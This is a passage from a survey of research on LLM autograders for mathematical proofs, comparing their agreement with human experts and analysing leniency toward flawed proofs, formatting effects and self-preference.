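As with single grades, a narrow spread lowers the correlation even when the autograder is no worse. Suppose all the models are close to full marks and their true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. With e = 2 and 30 problems, the correlation is 0.48, compared with 0.97 when the standard deviation is 1.5. The typical error in a model's average is 2/√30, or about 0.37 points, in both cases, which is small compared with a spread of 1.5 points but large compared with one of 0.2.

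Real errors probably shrink near full marks, because an autograder cannot give a perfect solution too many points. With e = 1, the correlation would be 0.74, still far below 0.97. Using more problems also raises the correlation, but the number needed rises steeply as the spread shrinks. With e = 2, a correlation of 0.95 requires 17 problems when the spread is 1.5 points and more than 900 when it is 0.2.

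The same thing happens among the lowest-scoring models. On the advanced problems in IMO-Bench, six of the 14 models scored below 8%, and the standard deviation of their averages is only about 0.09 points. The correlation of 0.93 across all 14 models gives little indication of whether ProofAutoGrader could rank these six correctly. A correlation between averages is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the models differ in ability. The typical error in a model's average applies more readily to a new group of models, provided their solutions are about as hard to grade.

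### Single solutions in other studies

Per-solution correlations can be high too. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on cryptography, partly with proof problems from university courses. On 306 solutions from 17 models answering 18 problems, the Pearson and Spearman correlations between automatic and expert scores were both 0.90. Under the assumptions used above, a Pearson correlation of 0.90 means that the errors were about half as widely spread as the human grades.

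Several features of this study make a high figure more likely. The autograders had scoring criteria and a reference answer for each problem. Each automatic score was the average of six gradings, three by GPT-5.1 and three by Gemini 3 Pro, so errors that vary from run to run partly cancelled. The 17 models ranged from older general models to strong reasoning models, which widened the spread of grades. Differences in difficulty between problems can also raise the figure, because grades based only on difficulty would still correlate with the experts' grades to some extent. The result shows that per-solution agreement can be good on coursework when autograders have criteria and reference answers, but it does not carry over directly to a single grading of an olympiad proof.

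Adding up scores within one piece of work also improves agreement. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), six models graded 92 students' class diagrams, which are drawings of how a program is organised, on a 40-point scheme. Most of the models agreed better with teaching assistants on the total than on individual criteria. The best correlation for totals was 0.80, with an average error of 3.2 points. A total can therefore be about right even when the scores for individual criteria are wrong, which matters if students receive those scores as feedback.

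For *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, reviewers read 50 automatic proof grades together with the autograder's reasons. They accepted 45, called four debatable and rejected one. The paper takes this as support for using the autograder to compare models, but warns of occasional errors on single proofs. Agreement might have been lower if the reviewers had graded the proofs without seeing the autograder's grades.

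### Newer graders on IMO-GradingBench

Three studies from 2026 tested autograders on the same 1,000 solutions, or on a sample of them. Zhang and colleagues ran ProofAutoGrader and also let their system modify it over 200 rounds. Accuracy on the full set rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the new version used the two middle categories more often. It labelled 43 of the "almost" solutions correctly, while the original labelled only 13 correctly and called 98 fully correct. The full set includes solutions that the system used for training and selection, so the 60.1% may be slightly inflated. On 100 solutions held out for testing, accuracy rose from 67% to 70%.

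On the full set, the Spearman correlations of Grayzel's three inexpensive models ranged from 0.70 to 0.74. Taking the median of their three grades raised the correlation to 0.77. On the sample of 200, Claude Opus 4.7's correlation was 0.72 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was slightly lower, but both were higher than those of all three inexpensive models. Pass/fail agreement was 80% to 88% across both sets, though this measure doesn't count grading errors that leave a solution on the same side of the pass mark.

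Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave the models neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, and counted a proof as correct only if experts had scored it 7. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort accepted 5% of the flawed proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort accepted 14%. However, every system in the comparison rejected at least 14% of the correct proofs.

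| Study | Grader | Extra material | Per-solution result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | o3 | None | 54.0% in the right category |
| Zhang and colleagues | ProofAutoGrader | Reference solution and marking scheme | 56.1% in the right category |
| Zhang and colleagues | Modified ProofAutoGrader | Reference solution and marking scheme | 60.1% in the right category |
| Grayzel | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Reference solution | Spearman 0.73 |
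| Grayzel, 200 solutions | Claude Opus 4.7 | Reference solution | Spearman 0.72 |
| Naik and colleagues | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | None | Accepts 5% of flawed proofs |

Because the statistics and pass marks differ, we can't tell how much newer models have improved on o3's 54%. GPT-5.2's low false acceptance rate suggests that models have become better at finding flaws without help. However, the correlations of about 0.7 show that graders released in 2026 still often disagreed with experts about what score a particular solution deserved.

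## How far human graders agree with each other

Experts disagree about what score a solution deserves, which limits how closely any autograder can match them. Researchers measure inter-rater agreement by having two or more people grade the same solutions independently. Agreement varies a great deal with the type of work, the grading scale and the graders' preparation.

### Agreement on mathematical proofs

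Before grading began for ProofBench, Ma and colleagues held a calibration phase in which their five experts aligned their judgements and agreed on rules for unusual cases. The experts also had a marking scheme for every problem. For 41% of the solutions, more than one expert gave a grade, and these grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

The judges for the Open Proof Corpus only had to pass or fail each proof. Where a proof had two judges, they agreed 90.4% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues use this figure to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

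(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives a p of about 5%. The true rate is probably higher, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error agree on the wrong grade. The estimate also assumes that judges are equally likely to misgrade good and flawed proofs, although most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. If all of them did, and if the double-graded proofs had the same 43% pass rate as the whole corpus, each judge would miss about 8% of the flawed proofs.

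Agreement was lower on research-level mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians wrote problems from their own fields and graded models' solutions from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution). Additional graders were recruited for 18 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two grades matched in 56.2% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.40. Graders agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7% of pairs, but on whether the solution contained incorrect logic in only 66.7%. Some of the additional graders had failed a solution because they did not know that a theorem it cited exists and applies, a mistake the problem's author is less likely to make.

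Easier mathematics doesn't guarantee better agreement. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) collected 65 solutions to first-year exercises at Imperial College London. Three experienced students wrote the solutions, sometimes including deliberate mistakes. One person graded all 65 from 0 to 5, and two others graded half each. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.49. Most solutions were good, and a narrow spread of quality lowers a correlation, but the grades also differed by 1.08 points on average, which is a lot on this scale.

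Teaching assistants on a single course agreed more closely. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Ribeiro, 2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants independently graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. For each part, they chose the description that fitted from a list of rubric items. A graduate and an undergraduate assistant chose the same item for the quality of the solution 86.7% of the time, and for the quality of the writing 95.3% of the time. Agreement about the solution ranged from 70% to 100% across the five parts.

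| Study | Graded by more than one person | Scale | Same grade | Within one point | Within one point if both guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 41% of 435 olympiad solutions | 0 to 7 | – | 87.5% | 34% |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 48 olympiad proofs with planted errors | 0 to 7 | 58% | 85% | 34% |
| Gohr and colleagues | 65 first-year solutions | 0 to 5 | 32.3% | 72.3% | 44% |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Solutions to 18 research-level problems | 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 89.6% | 63% |
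| Dekoninck and colleagues | About 10% of 5,062 proofs | Pass or fail | 90.4% | – | – |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | 30 answers in five parts | Rubric items | 86.7% | – | – |

The last column assumes that both graders pick grades at random, with every grade equally likely. With only four grades, they would be within a point of each other 63% of the time, so the 89.6% for research-level problems is much less impressive than the 87.5% for ProofBench.

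### Why graders differ and what brings them together

Education researchers have found similar disagreement over students' proofs. For *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), Robert Moore had four mathematicians score seven undergraduates' proofs of elementary theorems out of 10. On most of the proofs, the scores differed by at least 3 points. Moore attributes the differences to slips by the grader, the grader's general attitude to grading, judgements about how serious an error is and how much the student understood, and the context. According to Gohr and colleagues, differing views of seriousness accounted for more of the variation in Moore's study than slips did.

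In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, most disagreements came from judges' slips, likely in part because the judges only marked proofs correct or incorrect and their instructions defined which omissions a correct proof could contain. When graders give partial credit, they must also decide how many points to deduct for each error, and two people who have found the same error can reasonably deduct different amounts.

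Who graders think wrote an argument can also affect their verdict. For *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) interviewed nine mathematicians about six arguments, presented as the work of either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. Hiding which model wrote a solution, as Schmitt and colleagues did, prevents favouritism between models, but graders must still decide whether the writer could easily have filled a gap.

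Projects use calibration, shared marking schemes and adjudication to reduce these differences. Before the main grading for the Open Proof Corpus, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, and roughly 35% of the proofs had two judges. The organisers used the disagreements to find ambiguous instructions and rewrite them. Ma and colleagues say that partial credit is highly subjective and inconsistent without a clear marking scheme. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much calibration or a marking scheme helps.

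Adjudication comes after the independent grades. The ProofBench experts discussed their disagreements until they settled on a grade, while in the study of first-year exercises one of the researchers reviewed each disagreement and decided the grade. Adjudication improves the final grades, but it can't catch an error that every grader missed. It also doesn't affect the agreement figures in the table, which describe the independent grades.

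### The 0.70 threshold

Ospanov and colleagues took their minimum weighted kappa of 0.70 from essay scoring, where Williamson and colleagues (2012) proposed it in guidelines for high-stakes tests. If the threshold is read as a correlation, one set of grades accounts for about half (0.70²) of the variance in the other.

A correlation of 0.70 between the autograder's grades and human grades can be acceptable for a test with many questions, because errors partly cancel in the total. It is less reassuring for a single proof. If human grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the typical error is about 1.8 points, even after the best possible shift and rescaling of the autograder's grades.

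Essay-scoring researchers did not intend the figure to be used alone. Testing organisations also check how far machine–human agreement falls below agreement between two humans, and whether the machine's average score differs from the human average (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023, *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*). Williamson and colleagues treat agreement with human scores as only one of five kinds of evidence. The others are whether the system suits the purpose of the test, whether its scores relate to independent measures of ability, whether they are consistent across tasks and test forms, and how they affect different groups of test takers.

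### The argument for replacing a human grader

Comparisons with human agreement often serve an argument that runs as follows:

1. The autograder agrees with human graders as well as they agree with each other.
2. That level of agreement is good enough for the purpose.
3. The autograder's errors are of the same kind as a human grader's.
4. So the autograder can replace a human grader.

Dekoninck and colleagues argue for the first premise under the heading "LLMs Are Human Level Judges". GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time in one attempt and 90.8% when they took the majority of five, while two humans agreed with each other 90.4% of the time. The human figure comes from all the double-graded proofs in the corpus and the GPT-5 figures from only the 292 test proofs, so a gap of two or three points in either direction could be chance. Within that margin, GPT-5 was as good as a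 second human judge at deciding whether a proof should pass or fail.

In some other studies, models agreed with human graders less often than the graders agreed with each other. On ProofBench, the best autograder, built on o3, was within one point of the expert grade 77.7% of the time, ten percentage points less often than the experts were with each other. In the proof course, a grading system built from OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with graduate assistants about the quality of the solution 67.3% of the time and with undergraduate assistants 62.7% of the time. On the last part of the question, it agreed with each group a third of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 93% of the time. Both models are old now, and newer ones may well do better.

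#### A fair comparison

Some favourable results depend on comparing the autograder with an easier target than the human graders had. On the first-year exercises, GPT-4.1 wrote feedback on each solution and a second model turned the feedback into a grade. These grades had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.64 with the reconciled human grades, depending on the second model. That is higher than the 0.49 between the human graders, but reconciled grades are less noisy than one person's grades and so are easier to match.

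The size of the advantage can be estimated roughly. If a third human's grades correlated at 0.49 with those of each of the other two, they would correlate with the average of those two at 2 × 0.49 / √(2 + 2 × 0.49), or 0.57, because averaging partly cancels the two graders' errors. The reconciled grades are not a simple average, but the lower autograder figure is about what an equally good human grader would achieve.

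Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found the same effect in ratings of answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. On how well an answer met the task's requirements, the models' scores correlated at 0.52 with the average of three human raters, but at 0.42 with a single rater. The correlation between two human raters was 0.47.

#### BenGER's replacement test

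*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Calderon and colleagues, presents a formal test of whether a model can replace human graders. The test leaves out one human grader at a time and compares how closely the model's grades and the omitted person's grades match those of the remaining graders. It includes a small margin in the model's favor because a model is cheaper. The model passes if it matches or beats at least half of the human graders.

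In BenGER, Nagl and colleagues applied this test to German law exams. They selected 45 solutions to 15 cases. For each case, one person wrote a solution unaided, another wrote one with AI help, and a language model wrote a third. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution blind. On the 30 solutions that people wrote, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched or beat three of the five reviewers, which was enough to pass, while four other models failed.

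The evidence is thin, however. With only five reviewers, each one accounts for 20 percentage points of the result, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's share runs from 15% to 95%. Each reviewer had graded between 7 and 21 solutions, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100.

GPT-5.4-mini matched none of the reviewers on solutions written by language models. The small sample may partly explain this, since the test counts a match only when the statistical evidence is strong enough. But the model's correlation with the reviewers' average also dropped, from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.64 on model-written ones. This matters because most autograders in this field grade work by other models.

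The original test is designed for cases where the same people grade every item, which is rare for proofs. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human grades for each item, swaps one of them for the model's grade, and checks whether agreement within the group stays as high as in an all-human group. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

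#### Whether human agreement is good enough

A model can pass these tests easily if the human graders barely agree. In Nagl and colleagues' study, the highest and lowest of three reviewers' scores for the same exam were on average 23.9 points apart on a 100-point scale. Nagl and colleagues also cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders scored 15 beginners' law exams from 0 to 18. The gap between the highest and lowest grade for the same answer averaged 6.47 points. The pass mark in German law exams is 4, so a gap of that size can separate a clear fail from a comfortable pass.

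Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*. They had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three language models then rated from 1 to 5 how fully each analysis covered the four steps of the legal test, compared with the court's own reasoning. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does but works for any number of graders, was only 0.09 among the students and 0.41 among the models. The models' rank correlations with the students' average ratings ranged from 0.16 to 0.33.

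Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable, meaning consistent with each other, but not a valid substitute for human graders. The students' alpha is low partly because the scores covered a narrow range, with most ratings at 4 or 5. The students were within a point of each other 87% of the time, but they agreed so weakly on exact scores that their average is a poor standard. If alpha is treated as a correlation, a fourth student who agreed with the others at 0.09 would correlate with their average at about 0.14. Even a grader who perfectly captured what the three students had in common would reach only about 0.48.

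By that rough calculation, all three models tracked the students' average at least as well as another student would have. They satisfy the first premise of the replacement argument, but only because the students agreed so little with each other that the standard was low. The study is therefore stronger evidence that human agreement can be too weak to serve as a standard than that the models were wrong. However, both groups ranked the three prompts used to produce the analyses in the same order, so their average ratings were more dependable than their individual ones.

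#### Whether the errors are of the same kind

Two graders can agree with human experts equally often and still make different mistakes. Disagreements between the teaching assistants often arose because one of them had missed an error. Mahinpei and colleagues found that when o3-mini disagreed with the assistants, it had often identified a real error but judged it more serious than they did. It also penalised students for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's. These errors repeatedly affect the same students, while a human grader's oversights are more likely to be spread across different students.

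A model's grading errors may also depend on who wrote the solution. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 judged its own proofs correctly 76.9% of the time, a lower rate than for proofs by any of the three other models compared. This could be because a model that misunderstands something when writing a proof has the same misunderstanding when grading it.

Replacing several graders raises a further problem, because a second human reader is useful mainly for noticing what the first one missed. Models may overlook the same things. Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of raters on equal terms, always one against one, using 1,182 answers, five models and three people per answer:

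| What they rated | Model with model | Human with human | Model with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented information | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, models agreed with each other about as often as people agreed with each other, but models and people agreed much less. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The gap was much smaller for the task's requirements, which graders can check more objectively. Deciding whether a proof passes is probably more like checking requirements, and awarding partial credit is probably more like grading on the first two criteria, though grading these short answers is very different from both.

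Even if all three premises hold, at most they support replacing one human grader with a model while the others remain, because Calderon's test compares a model with one member of a group. Passing the test provides little evidence for grading with no humans at all, since nobody would then notice the errors that models share.

### Who is right when they disagree

When an autograder and a human disagree, the human may be wrong. Grayzel investigated this for the rule that passed a proof only if all three inexpensive models passed it. The rule passed 45 proofs that humans had failed and failed 76 that humans had passed. Grayzel gave a sample of 40 of these disputed proofs to a stronger model, GPT-5.5, with the same prompt and without the earlier grades.

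| Disputed solutions | Sample | GPT-5.5 sided with the autograders |
|---|---|---|
| Autograders pass, human fails | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| Autograders fail, human passes | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Total | 40 | 18 (45%) |

Wrongly passed solutions make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set of disputes. Weighting the two rows by their counts in the full set, 45 and 76, raises the total to about 48%.

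GPT-5.5 sided with the autograders in 18 of 40 disputes, but this doesn't establish that they were right in almost half of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 60%, which includes the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The result is consistent both with GPT-5.5 having no useful information about who was right and with the disputes really being evenly balanced, and the figures can't distinguish the two.

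GPT-5.5 may also share blind spots with the models it was checking, in which case its support for them is not independent evidence. Even when GPT-5.5 and the human graders both gave a failing grade to a proof that the autograders had passed, they often differed on how good the proof was. GPT-5.5 gave all of these proofs 0 or 1, on average 2.9 points away from the human grade, while many had a human grade of 4 or 5.

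Grayzel reports that GPT-5.5 typically accepted the broad argument, and that its explanations then depended on one technical decision, such as whether a solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The answer to a question like that depends on the competition's rules, so more mathematical ability doesn't settle it. Other disputes have a factual answer. If a grader gives a counterexample to a particular step, or shows that a cited theorem exists and applies, a human expert can check the claim without regrading the whole proof. If experts did this for a sample of disputes, without knowing which grader was human, the results would show how many of an autograder's apparent errors are real.

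## Flawed solutions that autograders accept

In one dispute between ProofAutoGrader and a human grader, a counterexample settles who was right. Problem PB-Basic-002 in IMO-ProofBench asks for a proof that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt for all positive x, y, z and t that satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The candidate solution starts from a standard fact, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means:

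x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^(1/4)

It then "substitutes" this into the given condition and concludes that

8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt

The solution infers B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C, where A = 2(x + y + z + t), B = 8(xyzt)^(1/4) and C = xyzt. This doesn't follow. If x = 81 and y = z = t = 1, the given condition A ≥ C holds because 168 ≥ 81, but B ≥ C is false because B is only 24.

The false inequality matters because it implies that xyzt is at most 16, and for products that small the result follows in one line. A correct proof also needs an argument for larger products, which the false step appears to rule out. The human grader gave the solution 0 out of 7. ProofAutoGrader had a reference solution and a marking scheme, yet it repeated the substitution in its written verdict and treated it as valid. Luong and colleagues write that it often misses plausible, easily overlooked errors like this one.

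Naik and colleagues examined flawed proofs that autograders had accepted and found two common patterns. In the first, the autograder repeats the faulty reasoning and approves it, as ProofAutoGrader did here. In the second, the proof has a gap, such as a missing case, and the autograder fills the gap with its own argument instead of reporting it. Their examples come from GPT-OSS-120B, but they saw both patterns in every model they tested.

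An autograder can also detect a flaw but penalize it too lightly. Ma and colleagues read through their best autograder's worst mistakes and found that it often treated fatal errors, such as an invalid reduction to a simpler problem, as minor gaps in justification.

### How often flawed proofs pass

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measures how often autograders accept flawed proofs in advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. The researchers took 272 problems in ten fields from textbooks and qualifying exams and reworded them to make memorised solutions less useful. Five models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts with PhD-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

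The possible grades are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and the pass mark is 0.9. A proof with a small oversight, such as an omitted edge case, gets 0.9 and passes. A proof with one small, isolated error gets 0.75 and fails.

Seven autograders from different model families then graded the same proofs on the same scale. They used marking schemes that the experts had edited to match their own criteria. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the autograders with them:

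| Autograder | Proofs passed | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Verdicts that differ from the experts' | Flawed share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 18% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 21% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 26% | 27% |

The whole-number figures can be calculated from the other figures and the experts' pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts best across the ten fields, but it still accepted 38% of the proofs they had failed. Llama 4 Maverick accepted about three quarters of those proofs.

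DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was only 4.5 points higher than the experts' because its errors partly cancelled out. The experts failed 32.3% of the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 accepted 39.6% of those, or about 13% of all proofs. It also rejected 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed, or about 8% of all proofs. In total, it reached the wrong verdict on 21% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer errors, even though its pass rate was further from the experts'.

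Average grades hide errors in the same way. GPT-5.2 Pro's average was 0.830 and the experts' was 0.795, a bias of only 0.035.

Some of the partial credit GPT-5.2 Pro gave is hard to defend. In a few cases the writing model had timed out, and the "solution" consisted of the problem statement and an error message. The experts gave these 0, while GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave 0.25 or 0.5, citing the restatement of the problem. Another problem asked for a function that is in L^p but in no other L^q. GPT-5.2 Pro correctly identified that the proposed function fails for every q below p, but still gave the solution 0.5 for partial progress. None of these solutions passed, but the partial credit raises the average grade.

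The 38% may still overstate how often a good autograder accepts a flawed solution. In the study by Naik and colleagues, GPT-5.2 accepted only 5% of flawed olympiad proofs. The output format is one likely reason for the difference. QEDBench required autograders to return a bare number and explain it only afterwards, which especially hurts models that don't reason before they answer. Naik and colleagues asked for an explanation with the verdict, and they also set GPT-5.2 to high reasoning effort.

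Gonzalez and colleagues also looked at runs in which the autograders could write an analysis before grading. The autograders often identified serious flaws in a solution and still graded it generously, so letting them reason first may not be enough to prevent lenient grading. The researchers learned this by reading the logs, which doesn't show how much the error rates changed.

Another reason is that the pass mark separates an "oversight", worth 0.9, from an "error", worth 0.75. Telling them apart is partly a matter of judgement, so some of the accepted proofs were probably near misses. GPT-5.2 may also have been stricter in the olympiad study, since every system there rejected at least 14% of the correct proofs, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.2 Pro in QEDBench.

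### Flaws inserted on purpose

When experts grade a model's proof, they may miss a flaw or disagree about what is wrong. Ospanov and colleagues reduced this uncertainty in their October 2026 study by adding flaws to correct solutions themselves. They took reference solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and matched each part to points in the marking scheme. For each new solution, they drew a target grade at random and inserted errors that should lower the score to that grade, such as imprecise notation or a lemma applied without justification. Errors in a fundamental step lower the grade more, because later points depend on that step.

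Two annotators independently graded the resulting 48 solutions, and neither was noticeably more generous. Their weighted kappa of 0.76 was higher than any model's, even when the models had the reference solution and the marking scheme.

Four of the models were tested in more detail with this extra material. When each graded every solution once with the same prompt, three of the four gave far too many points:

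| Autograder | Weighted kappa | Bias, in points out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 |

These solutions may be unusually difficult to grade. Most of the text comes from a correct proof and closely resembles the reference solution, so an autograder that checks for familiar steps will find nearly all of them. A flawed proof written by a model is more likely to rest on a wrong idea from the start. The test is good evidence that autograders miss local flaws in otherwise sound proofs, but it covers only six problems and doesn't give an error rate for model-written proofs in general.

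Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 produce flawed solutions in the same way, and trained two smaller models on them. Training made one of these, Qwen3.5-9B, much less generous on average. When it was given the reference solution and marking scheme, its bias on solutions of this kind fell from 3.23 points to 0.27. But it remained poor at telling which solutions deserved more points, as its weighted kappa rose only from 0.02 to 0.35.

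### Research problems and newer models

Autograders also accept flawed proofs of research-level results. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from research mathematics. Expert mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that an autograder had accepted, 10 to 20 from each model, and found that 17% to 33% were flawed, depending on the model. This is similar to the share in QEDBench, although the samples are small.

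There is some evidence that newer models grade less generously. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same proofs 0.34 points more on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave partial credit where the newer model gave 0, but also gave fewer 7s. On 90 proofs with human grades, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed more closely with the humans on every measure, but the improvement was modest, with the correlation rising from 0.74 to 0.77.

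Model size also affects how often autograders accept flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models. The smaller models' false acceptance rate was on average 13.3 percentage points higher, while false rejection rates differed by an average of only 1.1 points.

One strict prompt, which required step-by-step checking, brought the false acceptance rate close to zero for most models. But it also made them reject so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Leniency alone therefore can't explain the errors. If the autograders could tell correct proofs from flawed ones and were just too lenient, a stricter prompt would have improved their accuracy.

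### Polish and formatting

One explanation is that autograders reward proofs that look rigorous. Gonzalez and colleagues tested this by measuring how densely each proof used LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, since symbols and equations can make a proof look careful even when its logic is flawed. The correlation between this density and the grade was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5.2 Pro it was −0.04, which is not statistically significant.

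Formatting probably influences the two more generous models. If better proofs simply contained more symbols, the correlation should also have appeared in the results of GPT-5.2 Pro, which graded the same proofs and came closer to the experts' grades. But a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in grades, far too little to explain why Llama 4 Maverick passed three quarters of the flawed proofs.

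Autograders can also give too much credit for the structure of an argument. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 solutions on which their autograder differed from the experts by at least 2 points in two of its five runs. The autograder tended to over-grade solutions that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques, such as specially built transformations, even when the central claims were false. In QEDBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 to a graph theory proof and praised its structure. The expert gave it 0.5 because the proof never assumed that the graph was connected, which the result requires.

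Autograders aren't always lenient toward long, elaborate answers. For *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and three human experts graded proofs of 11 graduate-level problems in graph theory. GPT-4o passed 27% of the proofs by Mistral Large 3, while the experts passed 12%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was prompted to reason step by step, its proofs averaged more than 7,600 words, and GPT-4o passed none of them, while the experts passed 18%. Without that prompt, Gemini's proofs were still almost 4,000 words long, but GPT-4o passed 36% and the experts 21%. Each group had only 11 proofs, so a single proof changes GPT-4o's pass rate by 9 points. That is too few proofs to show whether length generally makes GPT-4o more or less lenient.

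### Problems the autograder cannot solve

An autograder might miss flaws because the problem is too hard for it. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a finding by Krumdick and colleagues that language models judge poorly on problems they can't solve. A result from Ma and colleagues also fits this explanation. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 over-graded weak proofs (worth 0 to 2 points) by 1.7 points on average. It gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than when it had that material. A model that can't identify what a full solution requires can't judge how complete a proof is, and its grades move towards the middle.

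But being better at solving problems doesn't always make a model much better at grading. Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) earned more than three times as many points as o3 on the advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench, yet the two were about equally accurate at grading solutions to those problems in IMO-GradingBench.

Naik and colleagues examined more directly whether small models lack the ability to find errors. They took 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, using the reference solution and marking scheme. An AI coding agent then searched for prompts that would get GPT-OSS-120B to find the same errors. One prompt told the model to check every logical inference. Another used the model's tendency to fill gaps as a way to find them, by telling it to repair the proof and to fail the proof if the repair was more than trivial.

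With 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of the 140 errors, but it found only 108 with the strictest single prompt. Using the same 12 prompts, the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B also flagged 137 of the proofs as flawed, and 85% of the errors it reported matched the descriptions.

So the models could recognise most of these errors when directed to the right kind of check. PB-Basic-002 also suggests that they had the ability, since spotting its error takes only elementary logic and doesn't require being able to solve the problem. The result is weaker evidence that they can grade well, because an error counted as found if any of the 12 prompts exposed it. A useful grader must also dismiss false alarms, and some of the prompts rejected more than a third of correct proofs.

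### Preference for a model's own work

Autograders may also favour solutions written by their own model or model family. This is difficult to measure, because a model that writes better solutions than others should give its own solutions higher grades. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for failing to separate this legitimate preference from bias. Testing for bias fairly requires comparing grades for solutions of the same quality.

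Gonzalez and colleagues estimated the effect of sharing a model family with a regression that accounts for the experts' grade, each autograder's general strictness and the difficulty of the proof. The effect was close to zero or slightly negative for Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. For Gemini it was +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.2 points out of 7. One complication is that GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the marking schemes, which could have brought the official criteria closer to its own, although experts later revised them.

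The results from ProofBench are mixed. The table shows each autograder's bias, in points out of 7, for each model that wrote solutions. All three autograders had the reference solution and marking scheme.

| Autograder | Solutions by o3 | Solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Solutions by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

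Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 over-graded their own solutions, while o3 graded its own more harshly than the others'. But all three autograders graded Gemini's solutions the most leniently, or nearly so, so part of Gemini's +1.42 is not due to self-preference. DeepSeek-R1 over-graded Gemini's solutions almost as much as its own.

A rough correction subtracts each autograder's average bias and each writer's average bias, then adds back the overall average. After this correction, the remaining self-preference is about 0.4 points for Gemini and 0.2 points for each of the other two. Even o3 was less harsh on its own solutions than the two averages would predict. These effects are about as large as the Gemini effect in QEDBench, and with 145 solutions per writer, they could partly be chance.

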